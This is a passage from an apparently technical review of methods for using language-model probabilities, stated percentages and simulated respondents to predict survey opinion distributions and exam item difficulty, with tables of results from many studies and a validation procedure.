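Suh and colleagues trained four base models this way on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,229 Pew questions and the answers 22 US groups gave. They tested the models on OpinionQA, which covers other Pew polls, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table compares each model's average Wasserstein distance after training with its best result from prompting alone.

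| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Resampled people | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

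After training, Llama-3-70B went from 27% to 57% of the way between the uniform baseline and resampled people on new questions from OpinionQA. A 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well. But even the best model's distance from the human answers was three times the limit set by resampling.

The gains extended to groups that weren't in the training data. For Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the original model and resampled people for the 22 training groups, and 44.7% for age groups left out of training. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral-7B's distance to 0.07, though this extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

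### How much of the gain depends on the group

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models with the same loss on World Values Survey answers to 150 questions in 46 countries. They tested the models on 61 new questions about politics and on countries left out of training. As a control, they replaced the country in the test prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for the post-trained Llama-3-8B as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better.

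| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country in the prompt | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

New questions were clearly harder to predict than new countries. Between 76% and 89% of the gain in the table remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Averaged over all tests, the share that remained ranged from 47% to 90% across the seven models. Most of this Llama model's improvement therefore came from learning what answers to such questions generally look like, and less from learning how countries differ. The predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers did.

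When the question is already in the training data, a simple alternative to fine-tuning is to average the other countries' answers. Cao and colleagues report a score of only 0.509 for this method on the African countries. That is suspiciously low, since the fine-tuned model scored 0.826 when its prompt named the wrong country. The study is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning beats a simple average on familiar questions.

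Fine-tuning didn't fully remove order effects either. Shuffling the options lowered the score for African countries on the training questions from 0.881 to 0.820, erasing about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. But fine-tuning did improve results on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes, where the Llama model's score for one set of countries rose from 0.617 to 0.767.

The two studies had different results on whether a base or post-trained model is the better starting point. In Suh and colleagues' tests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B ended up worse than the base version, especially on the General Social Survey. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the post-trained Llama-3-8B started well behind its base version but finished slightly ahead, at 0.823 against 0.812.

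### Later tests of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has since proved reliable for correcting the spread of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four small models on individual people's answers from three surveys. With more than about 3,000 training answers, the median of the paper's concentration measure was within 10% of the human value in all twelve combinations of survey and model. However, a model with the right spread can still favour the wrong options.

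*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found in a preregistered test that fine-tuned models were better than the original at predicting which questions would produce varied answers, but no better at ranking questions by their average answer. Jo's results also favour fine-tuning over a single temperature. On unseen OpinionQA questions, fine-tuning reduced the small Llama model's Wasserstein distance to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for temperature scaling, and did not need people's answers to those questions.

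*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on 278 new questions and found a modest improvement over ordinary statistics. The model's average total variation distance was 0.0449, 12% lower than the 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics. Using the national result for every group gave 0.0556. However, nearly all the questions came from survey series that the model had seen in training.

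On later surveys that mostly repeated old questions, the fine-tuned model scored 0.0458. Assuming that each group's gap from the national result had stayed the same gave 0.0405, and leading general-purpose models scored 0.0372 to 0.0388. A researcher who has earlier answers to the same question should therefore try carrying them forward before training a model.

### Whether the trained probabilities describe the original model

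Fine-tuned probabilities are the wrong measurement for auditing a model's opinions, because the training replaces the opinions the audit is meant to find. Cao and colleagues' seven models had average scores between 0.613 and 0.765 before training and between 0.801 and 0.826 afterwards, so an auditor could learn very little from the final scores about how the models differed at the start.

Fine-tuned probabilities are better evidence of what the original model had learned about people, although they also reflect the new survey data. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on survey answers from people at only two levels of education. Its predictions for four other levels followed the human pattern, in which groups with similar education give similar answers. The original model must have learned something about how those levels relate, even though its option probabilities showed no such pattern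 before fine-tuning.

Better scores on a new topic are weaker evidence. Jo trained the small Llama model on one topic at a time, such as religion or technology, and its fit improved on almost every other topic. Jo suggests this is because opinions on the topics are related, but a model that had only learned to spread its probability more evenly would produce much the same result.

To separate these explanations, one could train a second copy of the model after swapping the survey distributions between questions with the same number of options. This copy could learn how spread out answers usually are, but not which answers belong to which question. The first copy's advantage over it on an unrelated topic would show how much of the improvement depends on the questions' content.

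Temperature scaling does not change the model or its ranking of the options, so the scaled probabilities are still evidence about the original model. The fitted temperature is also informative. A value of 3, for example, means that the model's log-probability gaps were about three times too large for the calibration questions. An auditor should still report the unscaled probabilities, because the scaled ones already include information from the people the model is being compared with.

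## Exam questions and other questions with a correct answer

Test developers usually try out a new exam question on hundreds or thousands of students before they use it. These trials are slow and expensive, and they can leak the question, so developers would like to use a model's probabilities to predict what share of test takers will answer correctly and how the rest will divide among the wrong options, called distractors.

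Unlike opinion questions, exam questions have a correct answer, and a capable model may give that answer a much higher probability than the share of people who choose it. Suppose 60% of students choose the right answer, and 25%, 10% and 5% choose the three distractors. The model may put 99.9% on the right answer, which leaves only 0.1% for the distractors that 40% of students chose.

### Item facility and item response curves

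Item facility is the share of test takers who answer a question correctly, so an easy question has a high facility. Facility depends on who takes the test, so the same question could have a facility of 0.9 among final-year students and 0.4 among beginners.

An item response curve separates the question from the group by giving the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. A common version has three parameters:

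P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average. The difficulty b sets where the curve rises, the discrimination a sets how steeply, and c is the chance that someone with very low ability guesses correctly. With a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 0.25, the probability of a correct answer is 27% at an ability of −2, 49% at 0 and 93% at 2.

A researcher can treat the model as a group of test takers and compare its probability for the right answer with the question's facility, or treat it as a single average test taker and compare that probability with the curve at θ = 0.

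### School and language exams

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) made both comparisons for 18 post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 549 reading, history and economics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school testing programme, and 504 Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. All had four options.

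The researchers averaged the option-letter probabilities over the four rotations of the options. They then fitted a separate temperature for each model and each subset of questions, such as eighth-grade history. They fitted these temperatures to the same student answers they used for scoring, so their results are an upper bound.

The uniform baseline is too easy to beat on an exam because students usually choose the right answer. Säuberli and colleagues therefore added a baseline that assigns the same fitted probability to the right answer on every question and divides the rest equally among the distractors. In the example above, it might predict 60% for the right answer and 13.3% for each distractor, which gives a total variation distance of 0.12.

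Larger models came closer to the students' answers, but only a few of the largest beat this second baseline significantly, and only on the easiest Cambridge level. The larger models may therefore have done better mostly because they identified the right answer more often. In one of the study's examples, many students chose a distractor that a small Qwen model gave almost no probability.

The correlation between facility and the probability of the right answer was highest on the same Cambridge level, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. It was generally weaker on the other exams and varied a lot between grades, with no clear effect of model size. Students' real answers had correlations close to 1 with the item response curves, while the models' answers had low correlations. On some fourth-grade history questions, the correlations were significantly negative, meaning the models tended to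 be more confident about the questions that students found harder.

The models' probabilities resembled each other much more than they resembled the students' results, so a pattern that appears in several models is weaker evidence about students than it seems. Säuberli and colleagues conclude that models without special training should not replace students in trials.

### Why a moderate correlation can hide a poor distribution

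A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are close to each other. The table gives an invented example with three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who answer correctly | 90% | 60% | 30% | |
| Model's probability for the right answer | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 39.6 points |
| The same guess for every question | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

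The model's estimates have a correlation of 1 with facility, but their average error is about twice that of guessing the same value for every question.

A researcher with results from earlier exams could rescale the model's probabilities to remove such an error, but a moderate correlation limits how much rescaling can help. If the correlation is r, the typical error after the best linear correction is √(1 − r²) times the error from predicting the average facility for every question. Säuberli and colleagues' best correlation, 0.56, would therefore reduce the error by 17%, and a correlation of 0.32 would reduce it by 5%. Both reductions are for predictions of facility and don't measure how well the model predicts people's choices among the distractors.

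The same problem can occur with opinion questions. In *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025) tested ten Llama and Mistral models on 2,998 survey questions. For every model, the entropy of the option probabilities correlated at 0.5 or higher with the entropy of people's answers. But the models' rankings of the options were about as far from people's rankings as random rankings would be. The average distance was 0.44 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and random rankings average 0.5.

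The entropy correlation is much stronger than the one for emotion labels described earlier, but part of it may arise because the questions had different numbers of options. Having more options can raise entropy for both models and people. Repeating the analysis separately for questions with two, three and four options would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Whether models make students' mistakes

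In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) left out the right answer to study the distractors directly. They collected 3,202 four-option questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. For each question, they calculated the correlation between a model's probabilities for the three distractors and the share of students who chose each one.

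The average correlation was 0.28 to 0.37 for Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters when the researchers used the probabilities of the option letters. It fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when they scored the text of each option without showing the model the others. They suggest that the letters work better because students also compare the options. These correlations would be just as high if the model gave the three distractors a combined probability of only 0.1%.

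The researchers also looked at the questions that models got wrong. Picking a distractor at random would match the students' most common mistake a third of the time. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, got 1,781 questions wrong and made the students' most common mistake on 51.6% of them. The largest, with 72 billion, got 435 wrong and made that mistake on 59.3%. This small increase may not mean that larger models imitate students better, because the two models got different sets of questions wrong. The questions a strong model gets wrong may be the ones with an especially tempting distractor.

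Liu and colleagues also report an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. It averaged 0.73 to 0.80 when models chose a letter, but a model whose mistakes are nearly random can score almost as well. When the researchers scored the option text, the smallest Qwen model's mistakes matched the students' first, second and third most common wrong answers 39%, 32% and 29% of the time, yet its alignment score was 0.65.

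These results show that models identify tempting distractors better than chance. This is compatible with Säuberli and colleagues' finding that hardly any model beat a baseline that treats the distractors alike, because a model can rank the options correctly and still get their shares wrong. Suppose students again answer 60/25/10/5 and a scaled model predicts 60/38/1.5/0.5. The model's ranking is correct, but its total variation distance from the students' answers is 0.13, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.12. This can happen because a single temperature has to fit both the share of students who answer correctly and how the rest divide among the distractors, and the best temperature for one may be wrong for the other.

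### Model uncertainty as a clue to difficulty

A model's probabilities can help predict how difficult a question is even if they are a poor estimate of the students' answers. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024) tested this in *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?*, using 451 unpublished questions from a university biopsychology course. They measured uncertainty from the letter probabilities, averaged over all six orders of the three options, and from how often a model chose the same answer when the order changed.

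Both measures correlated weakly with the share of students who chose each option, and the full distributions differed significantly from the students'. The correlations were lower for the weakest and strongest of the four models, which answered 74% and 90% of the questions correctly, than for the two in between. Zotos and colleagues expected the match to get worse as models improved.

Their second study, *Are You Doubtful?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024), combined the uncertainty of nine models with features of the question's text. A regression trained on several hundred questions with known results estimated facility from these inputs. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) on new questions, using the better of two ways of encoding the text.

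| Exam | Same guess for every question | Text only | Model uncertainty only | Text and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsychology | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| US medical licensing | 0.311 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.286 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.183 | 0.184 | 0.175 | 0.165 |

Adding uncertainty to the text features improved the estimates on all three exams, so the probabilities contain information about difficulty that the text features miss. The full method was still only modestly better than guessing the same difficulty for every question. It reduced the error by 18% on biopsychology, 8% on the medical exam and 10% on Cambridge reading.

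Zotos and colleagues point out that the method needs models that can answer the questions but aren't fully confident. Using several models of different strengths partly solves this, because the regression can give more weight to whichever ones are informative for a given exam. The method would probably still work poorly on primary-school exams, which even small models can now answer confidently.

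### Newer models and simulated ability

Recent studies confirm that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for students. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 13 open-weight models answer questions from two US licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the probability a model assigned to the right answer ranged in strength from 0.02 to 0.33 on the first exam and from 0.06 to 0.39 on the second.

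Mistral Small 3.1 did best on the doctors' exam and Llama 3.1 70B did best on the other, though both are fairly old models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest correlation on the doctors' exam and nearly the lowest on the other. It is a reasoning model, and the researchers read its probabilities after the written reasoning, which may have removed much of the uncertainty they wanted to measure.

Asking models to judge the difficulty worked better. In one version, the researchers gave a model two questions with their correct answers and asked which was harder for examinees. They compared each question with at least 40 others, in both orders, and combined the judgments into one difficulty scale. With this method, Google's Gemma 4 31B had correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 on the two exams, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 when it rated each question separately. For most models, 10 to 15 comparisons per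 question gave about 95% of the benefit.

A regression that combined pairwise judgments with basic features of the questions reached correlations of 0.43 and 0.45 on new questions. Adding probabilities and other signals from the models' own answers raised the correlations by 0.02 and 0.03, and neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a stronger commercial model, reached 0.44 and 0.49 with a single rating per question.

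Direct ratings are also unreliable. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams. The average correlation with real difficulty was 0.28, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). The estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale, so the models may have overestimated what students can do.

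The researchers also told models to act as students with low, average or high ability. No single role helped consistently, and models still answered correctly when told to act as weak students. However, averaging the difficulty estimates across roles raised the overall correlation from 0.28 to 0.35 and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Simulated roles therefore seem more useful for varying a model's judgment than for reproducing students' mistakes.

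*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) simulates classrooms by having language models answer mathematics questions as students of different skill levels, then fits an item response model to the answers. Language models that were weaker at mathematics often simulated struggling students better. This is consistent with the results from biopsychology and the licensing exams, although a model can also be too weak, since random mistakes would be no use for estimating difficulty.

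### Training on students' answers

Language models simulate students of a given ability level much better when they learn from students' answers what each level means. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) of the College Board, which runs the SAT, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on mathematics questions, some of which included images. They had 13.9 million answers to 4,848 questions and divided the students into 20 ability levels with labels such as "Basic" and "Highly advanced".

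The prompt gave the model an ability level, the question and its correct answer. Training then minimised the squared difference between the model's probability for each option letter and the share of students at that level who chose that option. Because the model was given the correct answer, it didn't have to solve the problem and only had to predict who would get it wrong.

For a new question, the researchers read the probability of the right answer at all 20 levels and fitted an item response curve to the results. The predicted difficulty correlated 0.85 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.75 and 0.68 for two models trained to predict difficulty directly from the text. Correlations were lower for the other parameters, at 0.48 for guessing and 0.31 for discrimination.

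Many of the questions were variations on a template, but Ormerod and Kim kept all the questions from one template together, so the model could not score well just by recognising a variation it had seen in training. The result is strong evidence that option-letter probabilities can predict difficulty after suitable training. It does not show how well the method would work in other subjects or with far fewer answers to train on. Ormerod and Kim also did not report how accurately the model predicted the share of students who chose each distractor.

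### A language game

Psychologists and linguists also use questions that have a best answer but don't come from exams. In *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) studied a game about how people infer what a speaker means. In one half of the game, participants guessed which object a speaker was describing. Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The blue square is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". In the other half, participants chose a word to describe an object.

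The researchers created 100 versions with different objects and orders, and had 302 people play four rounds each. They then compared people's choices with the log-probabilities that GPT-3.5 and six Llama 2 models gave the options, after fitting a temperature and a rate of random mistakes. All seven models' predictions for individual versions failed a statistical check. The models favoured the wrong answer in some versions and the right one in others, but people's choices did not follow this pattern.

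Each version had only about six human answers for each half of the game, too few to measure small differences between versions. But a simple theory of communication that made the same prediction for every version passed the check, so the large differences the models predicted were probably errors. Some of these errors may have come from the order of the options, because the researchers did not average the predictions over different orders.

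Predictions for the game as a whole were sometimes better. Franke and colleagues tried three ways of combining the versions, and only one matched people in both halves of the game for GPT-3.5. It counted how often each type of answer was the model's top answer across the versions, then adjusted the counts with a fitted exponent. Among six Llama 2 models, the same method matched people's choice of words in five but their interpretations in only one.

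The researchers describe such a match as "right for the wrong reasons", because the model's predictions for the individual versions are wrong. Suppose 80% of people choose the best answer in each of ten versions, while a model puts all its probability on that answer in eight versions and none in the other two. The model's average is also 80%, but its error is 20 percentage points in eight versions and 80 points in the other two.

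## Choosing a method for the purpose at hand

A researcher may want to know what a model will say, what share of people hold a view, or how a set of realistic individuals would fill in a whole questionnaire. A method that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another.

| Purpose | What log-probabilities offer | Usual first choice | What to validate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing what a model will say | The chance of each answer, if the reply is a single option letter | Log-probabilities for one-letter replies, repeated sampling for all others | Agreement with freely written replies |
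| Estimating what share of people hold a view | A usable estimate after correction with human data | Stated percentages from a strong model | Distance from real survey shares, next to simple baselines |
| Generating synthetic respondents | The probability of an answer given a person's other answers | Simulated individuals whose prompts include real answers | Combinations of answers |

### Describing what a model will say

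In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues call the log-probability distribution a model's behaviour and the stated percentages its knowledge. They had three open-weight models predict how people in 66 countries and regions would answer World Values Survey questions. The two distributions had different top answers on 37% of the questions. On those questions, a model that always outputs the most probable token (greedy decoding) will never give the answer that its stated percentages favour.

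This reasoning is sound for the study's own setup, where the prompt requires a single character and the first token is the whole reply, but it is weaker elsewhere. If the software samples from the unmodified probabilities, an option with 35% will appear in about 35% of replies even though it is never the top answer. If the model starts with a sentence or a chain of reasoning, the first token may be a poor guide to its eventual answer. The prompt also specified the answer of a typical respondent from a given country, so the result describes the model's answers in that role. The model may answer differently when a user asks for its own view.

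The 37% figure probably overstates the disagreement. The stated percentages were often close to even, and a distribution such as 26/25/25/24 barely has a top answer. Liu and colleagues also do not report averaging over option orders, so a bias toward certain letters could explain some of the mismatches.

Log-probabilities are the right choice when the system under study prompts the model for a single letter and uses it as the answer, as a program that sorts messages into categories might. They are also better than sampling at finding rare answers. If a model gives an answer once in 1,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies will miss it about 90% of the time, but a single request can return its probability.

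For a chatbot that answers in sentences, it is better to sample replies with the same system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting as in actual use. Refusals and answers that fit no option are then part of the result. With 100 replies, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for an answer that the model gives half the time.

Researchers also need to know what an interface does to the probabilities before returning them. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a single option a probability of 1 when the temperature was 0, so they had to use a temperature of 1.

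Stated percentages are unsuitable for this purpose, because they describe other people's answers and not the model's own.

### Estimating what share of people hold a view

For population estimates, the better method is the one whose distribution is closer to people's answers. Whether the model would give an answer itself doesn't matter, so the mismatch on 37% of questions is not a reason to reject stated percentages. The table gives the range across Liu and colleagues' three models. Entropy is normalized so that an even spread scores 1. Top-answer accuracy gives partial credit when the model's top answer is near the public's on the answer scale.

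| | People | Log-probabilities | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | | 0.765–0.804 | 0.843–0.875 |
| Entropy, with no country in the prompt | 0.766 | 0.17–0.51 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Top-answer accuracy | | 0.748–0.813 | 0.765–0.809 |

The two methods identified the most popular answer about equally well. Stated percentages fit people's answers better because their spread across the options was closer to that of people's answers, although slightly too even.

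Asking for the whole distribution also worked better in a test using a larger survey. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used a survey of about 60,000 Americans to test OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 demographic groups. Asking once for percentages was more accurate than simulating 20 individuals on 77.3% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The stated distributions were a little too spread out, while the simulated individuals' answers were far too similar. Gong and colleagues did not test log-probabilities.

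More elaborate prompts may not improve the estimate. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet state percentages for 30 personas in each group and averaged them. On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance was 0.151 when the prompt gave only the group's defining attribute, such as sex or age. It rose to 0.163 with personas based on shopping histories and 0.169 with those based on film reviews. Personas based on answers to other questions in the target survey worked better, and they improved with more of those questions.

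Log-probabilities are worth considering when a researcher has human answers for correcting them or training the model. Without correction, they did worse than the uniform baseline in the tests by Bang and colleagues and, for the most part, in those by Meister and colleagues.

### Mongolia and the proposed mixture

Stated percentages can also score well without much knowledge of the population. When the prompt named no country, the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B fit Mongolia second best of the 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread nearly evenly across the options, as the model's percentages were.

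| | Stated percentages | Uniform baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The alignment scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but the model beats the uniform baseline by nearly four times as much for the United States as for Mongolia. Comparing each country's score with its own baseline therefore explains most of the surprising similarity between the scores. Liu and colleagues don't rule out that the model's views really resemble Mongolians'.

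Their own remedy is to mix the two distributions. With ℓₖ for the log-probability distribution's share for option k and sₖ for the stated one, the mixture is

qₖ = w ℓₖ + (1 − w) sₖ

They choose the weight w to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages while giving it the same top answer as the log-probabilities. If t is that top answer, they minimise

TV(q, s) + λ max(0, largest other qₖ − qₜ)

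The second term is zero when option t leads, and it grows as other options pull further ahead of t. The constant λ sets how much this term counts. If the stated percentages are 40/35/15/10 and the log-probability distribution is 21/65/10/4, averaging them with a weight of 0.2 on the log-probabilities gives 36/41/14/9. This moves the second option into first place and otherwise changes little.

Liu and colleagues tested the mixture on six models and three sets of opinion questions. Its top answer matched the log-probabilities' top answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. But its average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.338, higher than the 0.288 for the stated percentages alone. The log-probabilities alone had a distance of about 0.51, judging by the study's other scores.

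The mixture is therefore worse than stated percentages for estimating population shares. Its average entropy was almost the same as people's, at 0.73 compared with 0.75, but its distributions were further from people's than the stated percentages were. It scores higher on the study's utility score because that score is the rate of agreement with the log-probabilities minus the distance from people's distributions, with equal weight on each.

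The mixture lowered Mongolia's rank for OLMo from second to tenth. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models score higher on countries for which they do better on a separate test of everyday cultural knowledge. This relationship was stronger for the mixture than for stated percentages in 10 of 12 comparisons, but all 12 used the same 11 countries, and none included the simpler step of subtracting the uniform baseline.

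The mixture makes most sense for a simulation that needs a realistic spread of opinion but must also keep the answer a particular model would give under greedy decoding.

### Services that sell option probabilities

Wu and Xiao compared option probabilities from the commercial model Jev with people's answers to Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. The table covers all six questions where the prompt described only the population. The last column gives the error of the uniform baseline, which assigns 50% to each of two options.

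| First option | Survey | Jev | Jev's error, in points | Baseline's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| Has debt from medical bills | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Public education will improve by 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| The country will be more divided by 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Men and women are similar as parents | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 | 16.5 |
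| Men and women are similar in what they are good at in the workplace | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 | 13.3 |

Jev's average error is 10.6 points and the baseline's is 13.6, so Jev has some information about these populations. But it does worse than the baseline on three of the six questions, and its output doesn't show which three.

The errors could be much larger when the prompt described a narrower group. Among women who said they had traditional values, 62.4% saw men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but Jev's estimate was 19.7%. Among men, the share was 56.3% for those with traditional values and 78.0% for the rest. Jev's estimates were 16.0% and 80.7%, a gap about three times the actual one.

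Jev's numbers may not be raw token probabilities, so these figures are not direct evidence about log-probabilities. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Jev's developer, TypeSafe, calls it "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture or training data. According to *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), TypeSafe's documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes". Several open imitations simply rescale the probabilities of option letters. A researcher has to check the numbers against survey shares in the same way, whatever their source.

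### Why correct shares can give the wrong respondents

Suppose that 50 of 100 people have credit-card debt and 50 have a car loan. The same 50 people might have both, or no one might have both. A simulation could match both shares exactly and still be badly wrong about how many people would struggle if interest rates rose.

If a share p of people have one kind of debt and a share r have the other, the share with both must lie between two limits:

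max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(p, r)

In Wu and Xiao's survey data, 52.1% of people had credit-card debt and 40.6% had a car loan, so the share with both could have been anything from 0 to 40.6%. It was 28.0%. Multiplying the two shares, which assumes the debts are unrelated, gives 21.1%.

A simulator can try to capture such links by generating one answer and including it in the prompt for the next. Log-probabilities suit this approach because a researcher can multiply the probabilities along each sequence of answers to get the exact share of every combination, without sampling simulated people. Wu and Xiao did this with Jev's probabilities for sets of three questions, taking the shares for the first question from the survey. In the set about debt, including the generated answer reduced the total variation distance over all eight combinations from 15.3% to 13.5%. But the estimated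 share of people with both debts, which a study of financial risk would need, was 16.1%, far below the real 28.0%.

The order of the questions also changed the simulated population. For a consistent set of probabilities,

P(card debt) × P(car loan given card debt) = P(car loan) × P(card debt given car loan)

Multiplying the share of people who have one debt by the share of those people who also have the other gives the share with both, and the result should be the same whichever debt comes first. A model that answers each prompt separately can give two different results. It might assign 50% to card debt and then 40% to a car loan among people with card debt, which gives 20% with both. In the other order, it might assign 30% to a car loan and then 50% to card debt among people with a loan, which gives 15%.

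Reversing the order of the last two questions moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations of answers in the debt example and 11.9% in a set of questions about race. When two distributions differ by a distance D, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the truth, so one of the two orders for the race questions must have had an error of at least 6.0%. A researcher could have calculated this using only the survey shares for the first question, without any human answers to the last two.

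The actual errors in the race example were much larger, at 30.7% and 24.2%. Predicting the two later answers separately still gave an error of 23.1%, although order can't affect that method. Predictions must therefore agree across orders to be accurate, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Wu and Xiao tested only a few selected questions with two options each, so their results don't show how common such errors are.

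### Generating synthetic respondents

Probabilities for separate questions have the same weakness in longer questionnaires. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 models that return option probabilities, including Jev, on a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. Averaged over respondents, the probabilities were much closer to the real shares than single rounded answers were. But 33 of 47 ordinary language models reproduced the correlations between questions better. One likely reason is that the ordinary models wrote all 68 answers in one reply, so each answer could depend on the earlier ones.

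Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated people's full sets of answers to 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured the distance from each real person to the simulated person with the most similar answers. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A score of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real people as another human sample would be, and higher scores are worse.

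| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Independent draws ignore every link between questions, but they beat all six models in the main test. After Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the shares, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so they contain some information about which answers go together. The Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces each question's shares and the correlations between pairs of questions, was still clearly better. The comparison favours the two statistical methods because the researchers fitted them to the same people they used for scoring.

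A copula can only produce answers to questions that real people have already answered. A language model is therefore most useful for new questions, which are also the hardest to validate. The best evidence so far, from *BehaviorBench*, supports giving each simulated person a real respondent's answers to other questions. Base models are another option, since their answers vary more than those of post-trained models when they answer as individuals. Generating several people in one request is risky because it can distort the relationships between answers, according to *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026). The paper also points out that using human data to correct one estimate does not validate the rest of a synthetic dataset.

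Demographic details alone predict individuals' answers poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four Claude and Llama models with a lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On the General Social Survey, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%.

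Chen and colleagues also found that the models typically exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold. Part of this may come from sample size. The researchers measured the models' gaps on about 100 simulated people per question and the human gaps on the whole survey, and chance widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups in a small sample. But chance can't explain the most extreme case, in which political views accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks and up to 67% in the models' answers.

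Suchecki and Florès propose two tests that would detect such a population. The details in a persona should predict the simulated person's answers about as well as they predict a real person's, and the simulated answers should vary along about as many independent dimensions as human answers do.

### A short validation procedure

The checks below apply to log-probabilities, stated percentages and simulated individuals, unless a step names a specific method. The researcher should decide beforehand how large an error would be acceptable for the study.

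1. **Hold out human data.** Set aside real answers to questions that resemble the new ones in topic, population and format, preferably from a survey conducted after the model's training. Use other questions to choose the prompt, temperature or mixture weight. To validate synthetic respondents, the held-out data must include several answers from each person.

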